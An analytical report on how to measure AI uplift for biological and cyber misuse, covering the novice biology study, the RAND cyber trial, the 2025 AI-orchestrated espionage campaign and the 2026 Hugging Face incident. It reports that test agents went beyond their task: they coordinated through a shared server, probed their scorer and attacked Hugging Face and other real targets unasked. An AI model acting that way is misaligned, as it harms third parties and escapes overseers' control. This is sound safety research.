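A crossover design needs fewer people. Each expert does one task with AI and another of similar difficulty without it. Half use AI first, and researchers compare each person's two results. If those results have a correlation of 0.7, 15 experts give as precise an estimate as 100 experts split between two arms. However, experts who use AI first may apply what they learned from it to the second task, which would make the uplift look smaller. Active Site has suggested extending its method to PhD students, who are easier to recruit than senior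 scientists and much more able than its novices to notice when a model is wrong.

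## Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026: novices with AI against AI alone

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) already includes a partial crossover. Researchers from SecureBio, Scale AI (a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers) and universities gave people without biology training a series of biology problems to solve on a computer. They also gave the problems to AI models working alone. Comparing the two sets of results shows how much of the models' ability reached the people using them.

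### Ten people who switched and 47 who didn't

The first group was ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities or social sciences. They answered 206 questions from six sets, alternating between using several AI models plus the internet and using the internet alone. The second group was 47 people with science backgrounds and programming experience, who did longer coding tasks and each stayed in one condition. *From Protocol to Pipette* calls the study a randomized controlled trial, but that description can fit only the second group, because people in the first group worked in both conditions and so were not randomly assigned to one arm.

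As in the crossover trials proposed for experts, people could apply what they learned from a model to questions they answered without it. But people who knew a better tool existed might also try less hard without it, which would make the uplift look larger.

Participants had up to 90 minutes for most questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task, including two hours of preparatory reading. Every half hour they submitted their best answer so far and their confidence in it. They could stop after half an hour without real progress. They timed themselves, and the researchers relied on them to follow the rules, a weaker safeguard against cheating than the firewalls in Active Site's laboratory.

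The models dated from mid-2025, as in that laboratory trial. Participants sent about a third of their messages to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, and only 11 percent of participants used it. According to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts. They were therefore probably better at using AI than most beginners in biology.

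### Why 4.16 is not "four times as accurate"

The study's main result is that novices with AI were "4.16 times more accurate" than novices without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. After statistical adjustment, AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent. Those two percentages give the following ratios:

Risk ratio = 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4

Odds ratio = (17 ÷ 83) ÷ (5 ÷ 95) = 3.9

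Rounding in the two percentages can explain the gap between 3.9 and 4.16, so the headline figure is an odds ratio. Novices with AI were right about 3.4 times as often as controls. If the control rate was exactly 5 percent, the confidence interval corresponds to a risk ratio between about 2.4 and 5.3. Even the low end is a large effect because it more than doubles the control rate.

The choice of ratio matters much more for one coding task, where the average score was 16.7 percent without AI and 77.8 percent with it. The risk ratio is 4.7, but the odds ratio is about 17. The scores would fit one success among six people without AI and seven among nine with it, which matches the 15 participants listed for the task. If those were the counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large only about 4 percent of the time, but the exact ratio would mean very little.

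### Scores with and without AI

AI helped on seven of the eight sets of problems. The table shows three sets on which it helped a lot and the one on which it did not help.

| Test | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| ABC-Bench, one coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
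| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

Novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The first test asks about troubleshooting in virology, and OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on it. The experts scored 22.2 percent on that test and 31.0 percent on the pathogen test, less than the novices with AI did on either. The experts did better on a third test, about molecular biology, where they scored 32.5 percent and the novices with AI scored 25.3 percent.

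This doesn't make the novices equal to experts, who presumably would also have scored higher with AI. The novices also judged their own answers poorly. When people with AI said they were 100 percent confident, they were right only about 45 percent of the time, compared with roughly 35 percent for people without it. Someone who relied on such answers throughout a long project would act on many wrong ones.

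Long-Form Virology, the 13-hour task, was the exception. Participants in both arms received the main scientific paper on the subject, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage, because nobody had to search for the method. That explanation is plausible, and it would mean that AI helps people less when they already have the right source. But the trial had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Giving the paper to only half of each arm would test the explanation. Scale Labs writes that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks, which is hard to reconcile with finding no gap on the longest task.

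Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 percent of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. They used a language model to search participants' notes for complaints about safeguards, so the figure mostly counts people who did not mention a problem. It may not be a share of people, because the study had 57 participants but the published percentages match fractions of 77. Each unit was probably one person's work on one task. When the researchers gave the 13-hour task to four models without a human participant, two refused most or all of the prompts, so safeguards evidently did block some requests, even if few participants wrote about it.

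### The three-condition design

Vaccaro and colleagues want every uplift trial to have at least three conditions:

- H: people alone, with the internet and other ordinary tools
- AI: the AI system alone, doing the same task
- HAI: people working with the AI system

An ordinary uplift trial compares only people without AI (H) and people with AI (HAI). Adding an AI-alone condition helps show whether people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer. If HAI and AI both score 40 percent, participants may have done little more than copy. The condition is also cheap because it requires no recruitment.

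The three scores give two ratios. Uplift is:

U = HAI ÷ H

Synergy compares the combination with whichever of its two parts does better alone:

S = HAI ÷ max(H, AI)

If S is above 1, people and AI achieve more together than either does alone. If U is above 1 but S is below 1, people do better with AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public tests of misuse, including tests by Anthropic, OpenAI and RAND, and give values of U for five of them and of S for none.

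Zhang and colleagues published enough scores to compare novices with AI and AI alone on several tests:

| Test | Novices with AI | AI alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | 0.51 |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 63.3% | 0.67 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | 1.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | 1.32 |

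The last column equals S whenever the AI alone does better than people alone. That was true of the molecular biology test, where the AI alone scored 49.2 percent, novices with AI scored 25.3 percent, and novices without AI scored lower still. S is therefore 25.3 ÷ 49.2, or 0.51, so novices with AI scored about half as high as the AI alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, people raised the AI's score from 21.1 to 27.8 percent. If the best model also beat novices without AI, S is 27.8 ÷ 21.1, or 1.32.

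The first result is much more secure than the second. The molecular biology test had 40 questions, which gives the novices' score a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way, and the AI scored 24 points higher. Humanity's Last Exam had only 18 questions. The novices' 27.8 percent corresponds to five correct answers and the best model's 21.1 percent to 3.8, so the apparent synergy amounts to about one question. Some participants had also found questions from this exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early. Zhang and colleagues take the result as a sign that people add particular value on open-ended problems, but it is too weak to support that.

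### How people can lower the AI's score

A novice who pasted each question into the strongest model and submitted its answer unchanged should, on average, match the AI alone. Most participants asked for direct answers at some point, but most also tried to check what the models told them. About half were unsure which model to believe when answers differed. A person with no biology training may replace a correct answer with a wrong one after trying to check it.

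Suppose the AI is right 49.2 percent of the time and novices relying on themselves are right 5 percent of the time. To end up at 25.3 percent, novices would have to replace the AI's answers with their own in a little over half of all cases, regardless of whether the AI was right. It seems unlikely that people who asked the models for answers so often would ignore them that much. Some of the loss probably came earlier, when novices chose a weaker model or left out part of the question. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, though the novices chose for themselves how much to defer.

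The same pattern appears outside biology. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and combine results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average. But in the comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better, people alone or AI alone. The same researchers had found this pattern across 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024).

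AI helped people most where it was stronger than they were, as it is when a novice faces a virology question. Both AI's help and synergy were greater when people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks. That comparison is exploratory, because experiments with divided work may differ in other ways. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* included a measurement of the AI alone, and researchers may be more likely to take that measurement when they expect the AI to do well. The averages also combine very different tasks, so they are a poor guide to the size of S in any particular misuse trial.

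### What a low S means for misuse

When S is below 1 because the AI alone is better, a trial with unskilled users understates what the AI makes possible. The size of the understatement follows from the two formulas. If AI is larger than H, then:

U ÷ S = (HAI ÷ H) ÷ (HAI ÷ AI) = AI ÷ H

The result is the uplift of someone who simply uses the AI's answers. On the molecular biology test, that uplift would have been about 1.9 times what was measured among the novices.

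The difference could change whether a company approves a model. Suppose the company measures a U of 2 and accepts anything up to 2.8, the lower threshold Anthropic used in 2025. If S is 0.51, a user who relied on the AI's answers would have an uplift of 3.9. The company would have approved the model because its participants used it badly. A determined attacker has time to learn to use the model effectively, and might also wait for a later one that copes better with poorly written prompts.

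U is still the right measure for the narrower question of what people like the participants achieve with today's models. Most would-be attackers may be no better at using AI than the participants were. But a company deciding whether a model is safe to release should also consider more capable users. Where the AI alone outscores people with AI, the company could report AI ÷ H next to U, which would take almost no extra work once the control arm has finished.

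Scale Labs concludes from the study that risk depends on both a model's capability and how people use it, and the scores support this. They don't show that users' mistakes reliably protect against misuse, because a user can stop overriding the model's good answers without learning any biology.

### Choosing the best model afterwards

The AI-alone scores of 49.2 and 63.3 percent appear to belong to whichever model did best on each test. A novice using several models didn't know in advance which that would be. Picking the best model afterwards also tends to inflate the score through luck. If four models each had an independent 40 percent chance of answering each of 40 questions correctly, the highest of their four scores would average about 48 percent.

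The choice between the average model and the best model as the baseline matters most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the average model scored only 10.7 percent. Novices with AI did 2.6 times as well as the average model but only 1.3 times as well as the best one. On the pathogen test, they matched the average model, so they would do worse than the best one. A fairer method is to choose the model on one set of questions and score it on another. This is also closer to what an attacker could do, because public rankings show which models are strong in biology.

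The formula for S has a similar bias, because it takes the larger of two measured scores. Suppose people alone and AI alone are equally good, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. The larger score will be about 3 points too high on average, so a combination exactly as good as either alone would seem slightly worse. This could explain an S of 0.95, but not an S of 0.51.

The AI-alone condition must also use the same task and scoring as the human condition, but for the 13-hour task it did not. The human participants had the main scientific paper, while the models had to find the literature through web searches. For one part, the instructions to humans accidentally left out a requirement worth three of the ten scoring criteria, so the researchers graded people on the other seven and the models on all ten. Refusals by two of the four models lowered the AI's average further. A value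 of S for this task would therefore be weak evidence of whether people added anything.

### Exam questions and real projects

Most of the questions were multiple choice, so longer answers earned no extra credit, though they may have in the trials of written plans. But these questions came with a precisely stated problem and a list of possible answers, which a novice with a real project would first have to work out.

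This affects both ratios. U may be too high, because a novice can paste in a technical question that they could not have written. S may be too low, because a complete question leaves the person little to add. On an open-ended project, an AI working alone might lack information that only the person at the bench can see, and the two together could do better than either alone. Not all the problems were multiple choice, though. AI also produced large gains on two coding tasks, while nobody in either arm scored on a third.

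For physical work, an AI without a robot scores zero, so S equals U. Hong and colleagues found no clear gain from AI in the laboratory. Even with a robot, it can be hard to say what "alone" means. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes an experiment from June 2025 in which a model wrote the code for a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. A human assistant gave the model instructions for the equipment and photographs of the robot's workspace, and passed on error messages. All three attempts succeeded. The assistant provided physical help and visual information but apparently no expertise, so the result falls between AI and HAI. Researchers will need to say exactly what the human did, particularly as AI agents take on more of a project.

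### From the AI's score to people's scores

Because the AI-alone condition has no participants, researchers can repeat it whenever a new model appears. In 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release model by itself on four sets of questions, including the virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests that the novices had taken. The model's virology score was the highest SecureBio had recorded for any model. Researchers can compare that score with the old control arm to get a new value of AI ÷ H within days, but the comparison doesn't show how novices would score with the new model.

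Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting U for new models from their benchmark scores, using a statistical formula fitted to earlier trials. Researchers would then run a human trial only as an occasional check or when the predicted uplift passed a threshold. The Scale AI and SecureBio results show how difficult such predictions will be. If an AI scored 60 percent alone, an S of 0.51 would predict about 31 percent for novices using it, the 0.67 from LAB-Bench would predict 40 percent, and the 1.00 from the pathogen test would predict 60 percent. Fitting a separate formula for each field, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, may not be enough, because all three values come from biology tests taken by the same ten people.

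## RAND and the UK AI Security Institute, 2026: a trial of cyberattack skills

Participants in a cyber trial can carry out a complete attack, as long as the target is a practice computer, whereas a biology trial has to stop well short of the harmful act. Success is also easier to judge in a cyber trial, because a participant either takes control of the machine or doesn't. But practice machines may not be enough like real ones. A researcher working on a cyber study told Paskov and colleagues that if they aren't, nobody has a reason to care about the uplift.

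### Meta's trial of Llama 3

Meta ran an early trial of this kind on its Llama 3 405B model, which Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) describe in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*. The participants were 62 Meta employees. Half were experienced hackers, and the other half, the novices, had technical backgrounds but no expertise in security. Everyone spent an hour attacking one practice computer with a search engine, then an hour attacking another with Llama as well. The model had no safeguards, but it ran in a chat window and couldn't act on the computers itself.

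An attack had four phases: surveying the target, finding a weakness, getting in and taking full control. Participants timed themselves, and the study's lead corrected the times using records of what they had typed.

Novices completed 39 phases with Llama and 32 without it, a gain of 22 percent (p = 0.34). None of them took full control of a computer in either hour. Experts completed 6 percent fewer phases with Llama than without it (p = 0.75).

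The hour with AI always came second, so these figures also include the effects of practice and tiredness. Wan and colleagues randomized which computer each person attacked first, but not whether they started with AI. If AI adds A phases and an hour's practice adds L, everyone's second hour is better by A + L. If half the participants had used AI first, their hour with AI would have been better by A − L, and averaging the two groups would have given A, the effect of AI alone.

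Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the novices' gain came from AI, chance or bias. Meta's main paper on the model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports that both groups "demonstrated insignificant uplift", which is easy to misread as meaning the uplift was tiny. Of the 31 novices, 22 thought they had learned faster with Llama, but participants' opinions of the model had almost no correlation with how much time they saved.

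### RAND's larger trial

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a trial from September 2025 to January 2026. Each arm had different people, which avoided the problem of order. There were 157 participants, half of whom could use AI. All were below expert level. RAND divided them into skill tiers, from novices to "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

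Participants in the AI arm used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as chatbots, and had eight hours. The tasks covered network operations, operating systems and software vulnerabilities, and formed three attack chains, each a series of steps ending in a successful attack.

AI had mostly insignificant effects on whether people completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed with or without AI.

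An 18-point gain would be important if it were real, but a trial of this size can't measure it precisely. Suppose half the participants were novices, with about 39 in each arm, and AI raised their completion rate from 30 to 48 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from a 3-point drop to a 39-point gain.

### Did novices gain more?

RAND suggests that the larger gain for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", where AI helps weaker performers most and so narrows their gap with stronger ones. The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker than the evidence that novices gained at all. If technical participants went from 60 to 65 percent, in groups of the same size, the interval around the 13-point difference between the two gains would run from about −17 to +43 points. Detecting a difference in uplift between two tiers of equal size generally takes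 about four times as many people as detecting an overall uplift of the same size.

The answer also depends on where each tier started. In this invented example, the gains match RAND's:

| Tier | Completed without AI | Completed with AI | Gain | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 40% | 58% | 18 points | 30% |
| Technical participants | 93% | 98% | 5 points | 71% |

Novices gain more in percentage points, but AI removes a much larger share of the technical participants' failures. Only 7 percent of the technical participants failed without AI, so they couldn't have gained 18 points.

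A smaller study does find larger gains among weaker performers. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues had 38 novices make 101 attempts at eight tasks. Those who worked with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). Among people who worked both ways, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 percent of their gap to the top performers. But if Che and colleagues ranked people by their results without AI, some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because people who do badly partly through bad luck tend to do better next time.

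Results from hacking competitions conflict. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes an event where 120 teams used AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, and 958 teams did not. About 73 percent of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46 percent of the others, and the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* describes another event, where 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, but most of the teams that could have benefited from one didn't use one.

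Teams at both competitions chose whether to use AI, so differences in skill and commitment may explain part of both patterns. RAND assigned AI at random, so its estimates of 18 and 5 points, though imprecise, are better evidence about AI's effect than the competitions' larger samples.

Skill may also matter differently when people use agents instead of chatbots. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent and found that people with more expertise in the subject got more work out of each instruction. But users chose their own tasks, so the analysis can't show how much a novice and an expert would each gain on the same attack.

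### Help at the first steps

In RAND's trial, AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue. "Execution" uplift, by contrast, is a boost across all the steps.

The two are hard to tell apart in a chain of steps where people drop out along the way. Suppose AI raises the chance of passing every step from 50 to 60 percent, which is pure execution uplift. After the first step, 60 percent of people with AI remain, compared with 50 percent of those without it. After the fifth, the figures are 7.8 and 3.1 percent, so the gap has shrunk from 10 points to less than 5. If RAND compared the shares of all participants who answered each question, AI could have seemed to help most at the start even though it helped equally throughout. The ratio between the shares grows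 from 1.2 to 2.5, which would make AI seem to help more at later steps.

Looking only at people who reach a later step doesn't solve this, for the same reason as with DNA assembly in Active Site's trial. People who needed AI to get started may be weaker at later steps, which would lower the AI group's pass rates there even if AI made nobody worse.

Early help could therefore add many successful attackers or hardly any. RAND recommends measuring bottlenecks, the steps where a little more help could quickly produce more successful attacks. If only 5 percent of people pass a step, AI that got everyone through it could raise completions as much as twentyfold, compared with at most 1.7 times if 60 percent already pass.

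The motivation part of onboarding is harder to interpret because participants knew which arm they were in. An attacker who keeps going because a chatbot makes the job look feasible is a real danger, and RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. But a control participant who gives up early because they are disappointed not to get AI would also widen the gap between the arms, and that wouldn't happen outside a trial. Paskov and colleagues treat participants' expectations about AI as either a bias to remove or a normal part of using it, depending on the research question. RAND's trial can't separate the effect of encouragement from that of disappointment, though giving the control arm some other appealing tool might help.

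### Why finishing times can mislead

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. RAND found neither speed-up statistically significant. Both figures also leave out participants who didn't finish, and AI can change who finishes.

Suppose four people would need 4, 6, 12 and 14 hours for a task without AI, and half as long with it. If the time limit is eight hours, only two of them finish without AI, in an average of 5 hours. With AI, all four finish, in 2, 3, 6 and 7 hours, an average of 4.5. Comparing only the people who finished makes those with AI look about 1.1 times as fast, although AI doubled everyone's speed.

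The bias can also make AI look more helpful than it is. Suppose three people would finish in 3, 5 and 7 hours without AI. With AI, nobody works faster, but a wrong answer from the AI leads the slowest person to give up. The average time among finishers drops from 5 hours to 4, so AI seems to make people 1.25 times faster.

In RAND's trial, more novices completed the easiest chain with AI than without it. The additional finishers were probably slower than average, in which case the figure of 2.2 understates how much AI sped novices up. The technical participants' figure of 1.4 probably has less of this bias, because AI changed their completion rate less. Comparing the two figures is therefore a poor way to judge which tier gained more speed.

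A better analysis counts people who run out of time as still working. Each time somebody finishes, the log-rank test compares the number of finishers in each arm with the number expected given how many people are still working in it, then adds up the differences. Wan and colleagues used it in Meta's trial. Novices who reached the same phases in both hours took about nine minutes less per phase with Llama in a one-hour task, but the log-rank test gave a p-value of 0.34. A simpler approach is to report the share of everyone in each arm who has finished by each hour. In the example with four people, one person without AI and two with it would have finished after five hours, and two without it and four with it after eight.

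### Trials with safeguards on or off

Half of the participants with AI in RAND's trial encountered refusals, and 40 percent of those, or about a fifth of the AI arm, had to follow up three or more times. This result is compatible with the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, in which few participants complained about safeguards.

RAND reports that the refusals made participants less efficient. Comparing people who met refusals with people who didn't couldn't show how much less, because those who got furthest into an attack probably asked the most suspicious questions and so met the most refusals.

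A trial with safeguards off estimates what the model could do for someone who gets around them, while a trial with safeguards on estimates what people can do with the product as companies offer it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says its members make two corresponding decisions, whether a model has reached a capability threshold and which safeguards are sufficient. If a company used a trial with safeguards on to decide whether a model needs them, it might remove the safeguards that had kept the uplift low.

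Researchers could answer both questions with a three-arm trial. Suppose 10 percent of people succeed without AI, 12 percent with a safeguarded model and 25 percent with the same model unsafeguarded. The model's potential uplift is then 15 percentage points, of which the safeguards prevent 13. RAND's design would measure only the remaining 2. The small effects it found could mean that the models' potential uplift was small, or that it was large and safeguards blocked some of it.

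Meta tested Llama 3 without safeguards, which made sense because anyone can download the model and run it without Meta's filters. RAND kept the safeguards on, which is more realistic for low-skilled attackers who use an ordinary chatbot, but its result holds only while the safeguards work. If someone publishes an easy way around them, the same people could get much more help from the same model.

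Safeguards may also change during a trial. The researcher who worried about realistic tasks also reported many more refusals from "the same exact model" after an update. A change like this partway through a five-month trial would give early and late participants different treatments. The comparison between arms would still be fair if people joined both arms at the same rate throughout, but it would measure the average effect of several systems. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees want companies to guarantee researchers a fixed version of the model for the length of a study.

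### When nearly everyone fails

The failures on RAND's harder chains are some evidence about absolute risk. If none of the roughly 78 people with AI had completed a given chain, the true success rate for people like them would probably be below 4 percent, so AI could have added at most about 4 percentage points under the trial's conditions.

That limit is less reassuring for cyberattacks than for biology, because attempts take few resources and many people can make them. If the true success rate were 1 percent, a group of 78 would have a 46 percent chance of no successes, yet 10,000 attackers would succeed about 100 times. The trial also can't show whether AI left a tiny chance of success unchanged or multiplied it by fifty. Active Site's laboratory trial, where about 6 percent of participants completed the core tasks, had a milder form of this problem.

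A score of zero also doesn't show how close people came. Someone who fails at the last step might need only a slightly better model, while someone who never gets started might need a completely different kind of help. For this reason, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends measuring success at several points along a task. Che and colleagues detected a difference with only 38 people by counting steps. But partial progress can't replace completion as the main outcome, because a gain of one step may come entirely from the easy early steps.

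In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND gave the trial's harder chains to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the newer Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only to deal with stalled processes. RAND published the paper less than a month after the trial's results.

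The retest changed both the models and the way of using them, so it can't show which mattered more. Sperisen and colleagues could find out by also running the August 2025 models as agents and the newer models as chatbots. They also saw one model build on another model's earlier progress on a target, so not every run was a fresh start. Still, an agent needs so little time and guidance that the trial's result clearly no longer describes what AI makes possible.

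One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that people confuse how well participants use AI now with how well they might use it after a few years' practice. RAND's trial measured the first, using the chatbots available at the time. Even then, its participants' failures were weak evidence about the second, because people could also get better results by handing the work over to AI.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. This is a plausible inference, but the researchers ran the agent themselves and didn't test whether novices could. A new trial could check by giving novices the agent and the same eight hours. If the novices let the agent work on its own, nearly everyone in the AI arm might finish while nearly everyone in the control arm still failed, and even a small trial would be enough to detect the difference.

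But such a trial could no longer distinguish a good agent from a better one. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect an attack and respond. This would make the tests more realistic but also more expensive, and the results would depend on how good the defenders are. Passive targets are already close to their limit as a test of AI alone. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that two models completed the AI Security Institute's most difficult simulated company network.

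## Cyberattacks carried out mostly by AI agents

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, attackers handed most of the work to AI agents. Agents also broke into Hugging Face in 2026, though no person had asked for the attack. An uplift trial needs a participant who is trying to do something, as well as a treatment and a control arm, so it fits the espionage campaign fairly well but not the Hugging Face break-in.

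### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation in which Claude did most of the hacking. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss (*Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group misled Claude about the purpose of the work, and Claude then carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation on its own.

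People still chose the targets and made the main decisions. Anthropic estimates that they stepped in at perhaps four to six points in a campaign, for example to approve the move from studying a target to attacking it, or to decide which data to take. Only a few of the attempts succeeded. Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work or presented public information as secret, so someone had to check its results.

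Some security researchers doubted this account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, found it hard to believe that attackers were getting so much more out of the models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, saw little new in the attackers' methods and objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other defenders check its account. Outsiders can't recalculate the 80 to 90 percent figure because they don't have the attackers' sessions with Claude.

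In the terms of an uplift trial, the group is the participant and Claude, working as an agent, is the treatment. The control arm would be the same group, or a similar one, with its usual staff and tools. Uplift is what the group achieved with Claude minus what it would have achieved without it. Nobody knows the second quantity, because Anthropic could observe the group only while it was using Claude. A realistic control group could also have used another company's model, or one that anyone can download, so Claude's contribution may be smaller than that of AI in general.

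The figure of 80 to 90 percent is easily mistaken for a measure of uplift. If AI takes over a share s of the work that people would otherwise have done, the same staff can handle more attacks:

Attacks the same staff can handle = 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as many

That would be five times as many at 80 percent and ten times as many at 90 percent. But the AI's share of the work done may not equal the share of work it saves. Suppose an attack normally takes a team 100 actions. With AI, the team still performs those 100, and the agent adds 900 of its own, most of them dead ends. The agent has then done 90 percent of the work but saved the team no work. The 2025 campaign presumably fell somewhere between these extremes, but the percentage alone isn't enough to tell where.

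### More attacks by the same people

A state hacking group can already break into many of its targets without AI, so agents may not improve its chances against any one of them. The benefit is that the group can delegate work and attack more targets at once. An invented example shows how this could increase the harm even if the agents are worse hackers than the people they replace:

| | Without agents | With agents |
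|---|---|---|
| Targets attacked in a month | 6 | 30 |
| Chance of success per target | 1 in 3 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected successful break-ins | 2 | 3 |

The group breaks into 50% more organizations with AI agents, but a trial that gave every team one target would produce a risk ratio of 0.3, suggesting that AI made the group much worse. Such a trial can't detect that the agents increased the number of attempts per actor, which is part of the formula for expected harm. Researchers could detect the increase by counting each team's successes over a month, but they would need dozens of realistic targets and teams willing to stay that long.

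The same delegation could affect an unskilled attacker differently. Someone who could not break into anything alone would mainly gain a better chance of success, which uplift trials with novices already measure. The 2025 campaign is weak evidence about novices because the group behind it had state backing and presumably knew which targets were worth attacking and could tell when Claude's reports looked wrong.

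### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent must break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI (2026) explained, in its first account of its part in the incident, that it had run the test without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and use one particular weakness in its program.

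Some of the exercises were impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the practice programs cannot be broken into using the required weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of the company's models. During the incident, 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

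Agents that were stuck found a way to leave each other messages on a shared server. By METR's count, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files over five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and got some private data before the company shut them out.

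OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for solutions to the exercises, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Agents had already found a way to produce the hidden codes, but after reading the paper about ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to also check how the codes had been obtained. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

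There is reason for some caution about METR's finding on motive. Its team of three spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave most of the reading of more than a thousand very long transcripts to GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model accounted for about 5 percent of the agents involved, and METR warns that its summaries may be too charitable to them. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report.

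OpenAI and METR both report that no person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI, which ran the test, wrote that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Many of the agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, and a few refused.

### Nobody to put in the trial

The researchers who launched the test are the most obvious choice of participants. They would not have broken into Hugging Face without the models, and a break-in happened with the models, so Y(1) − Y(0) is 1 − 0, or 1. But because the researchers weren't trying to break in, this difference measures the effect of running the test, not an improvement in anyone's performance.

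An uplift trial could perhaps use the agents as participants and access to the message board as the treatment. METR thinks the agents together reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. However, the agents that found the board were not a random sample. Many had impossible exercises, and OpenAI found that the incident mostly involved agents that had used an exceptionally large amount of computing. Randomizing access to the board would remove that bias, but neither arm would include a person.

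Researchers can still do controlled experiments by assigning runs of an agent, instead of people, to different conditions. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT, which suggests that the test conditions contributed a great deal to the incident. But this experiment measured how often AI does something harmful unasked, and a model that very rarely does so could still give a willing attacker enormous help.

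The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident. Its *Incident Report* says that during a routine cyber test, agents with open internet access and some safety filters off took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

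Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 15 percent if the runs were independent. If better safeguards cut the true rate a hundredfold, another 122 runs would produce no incidents about nine times in ten. They would produce none about as often after a thousandfold cut. Tests of this size can therefore detect a serious problem but can't measure how rare it has become.

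The espionage campaign was delegated misuse, in which people want to cause harm and leave most of the work to AI. At Hugging Face, no person wanted the harm. One attack could include both intended and unintended harm. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to steal data from one company, and the agent, without asking, breaks into a supplier to get it. The theft is delegated misuse, but the criminal may never have wanted the break-in. An uplift trial that scored only the theft would miss part of the damage.

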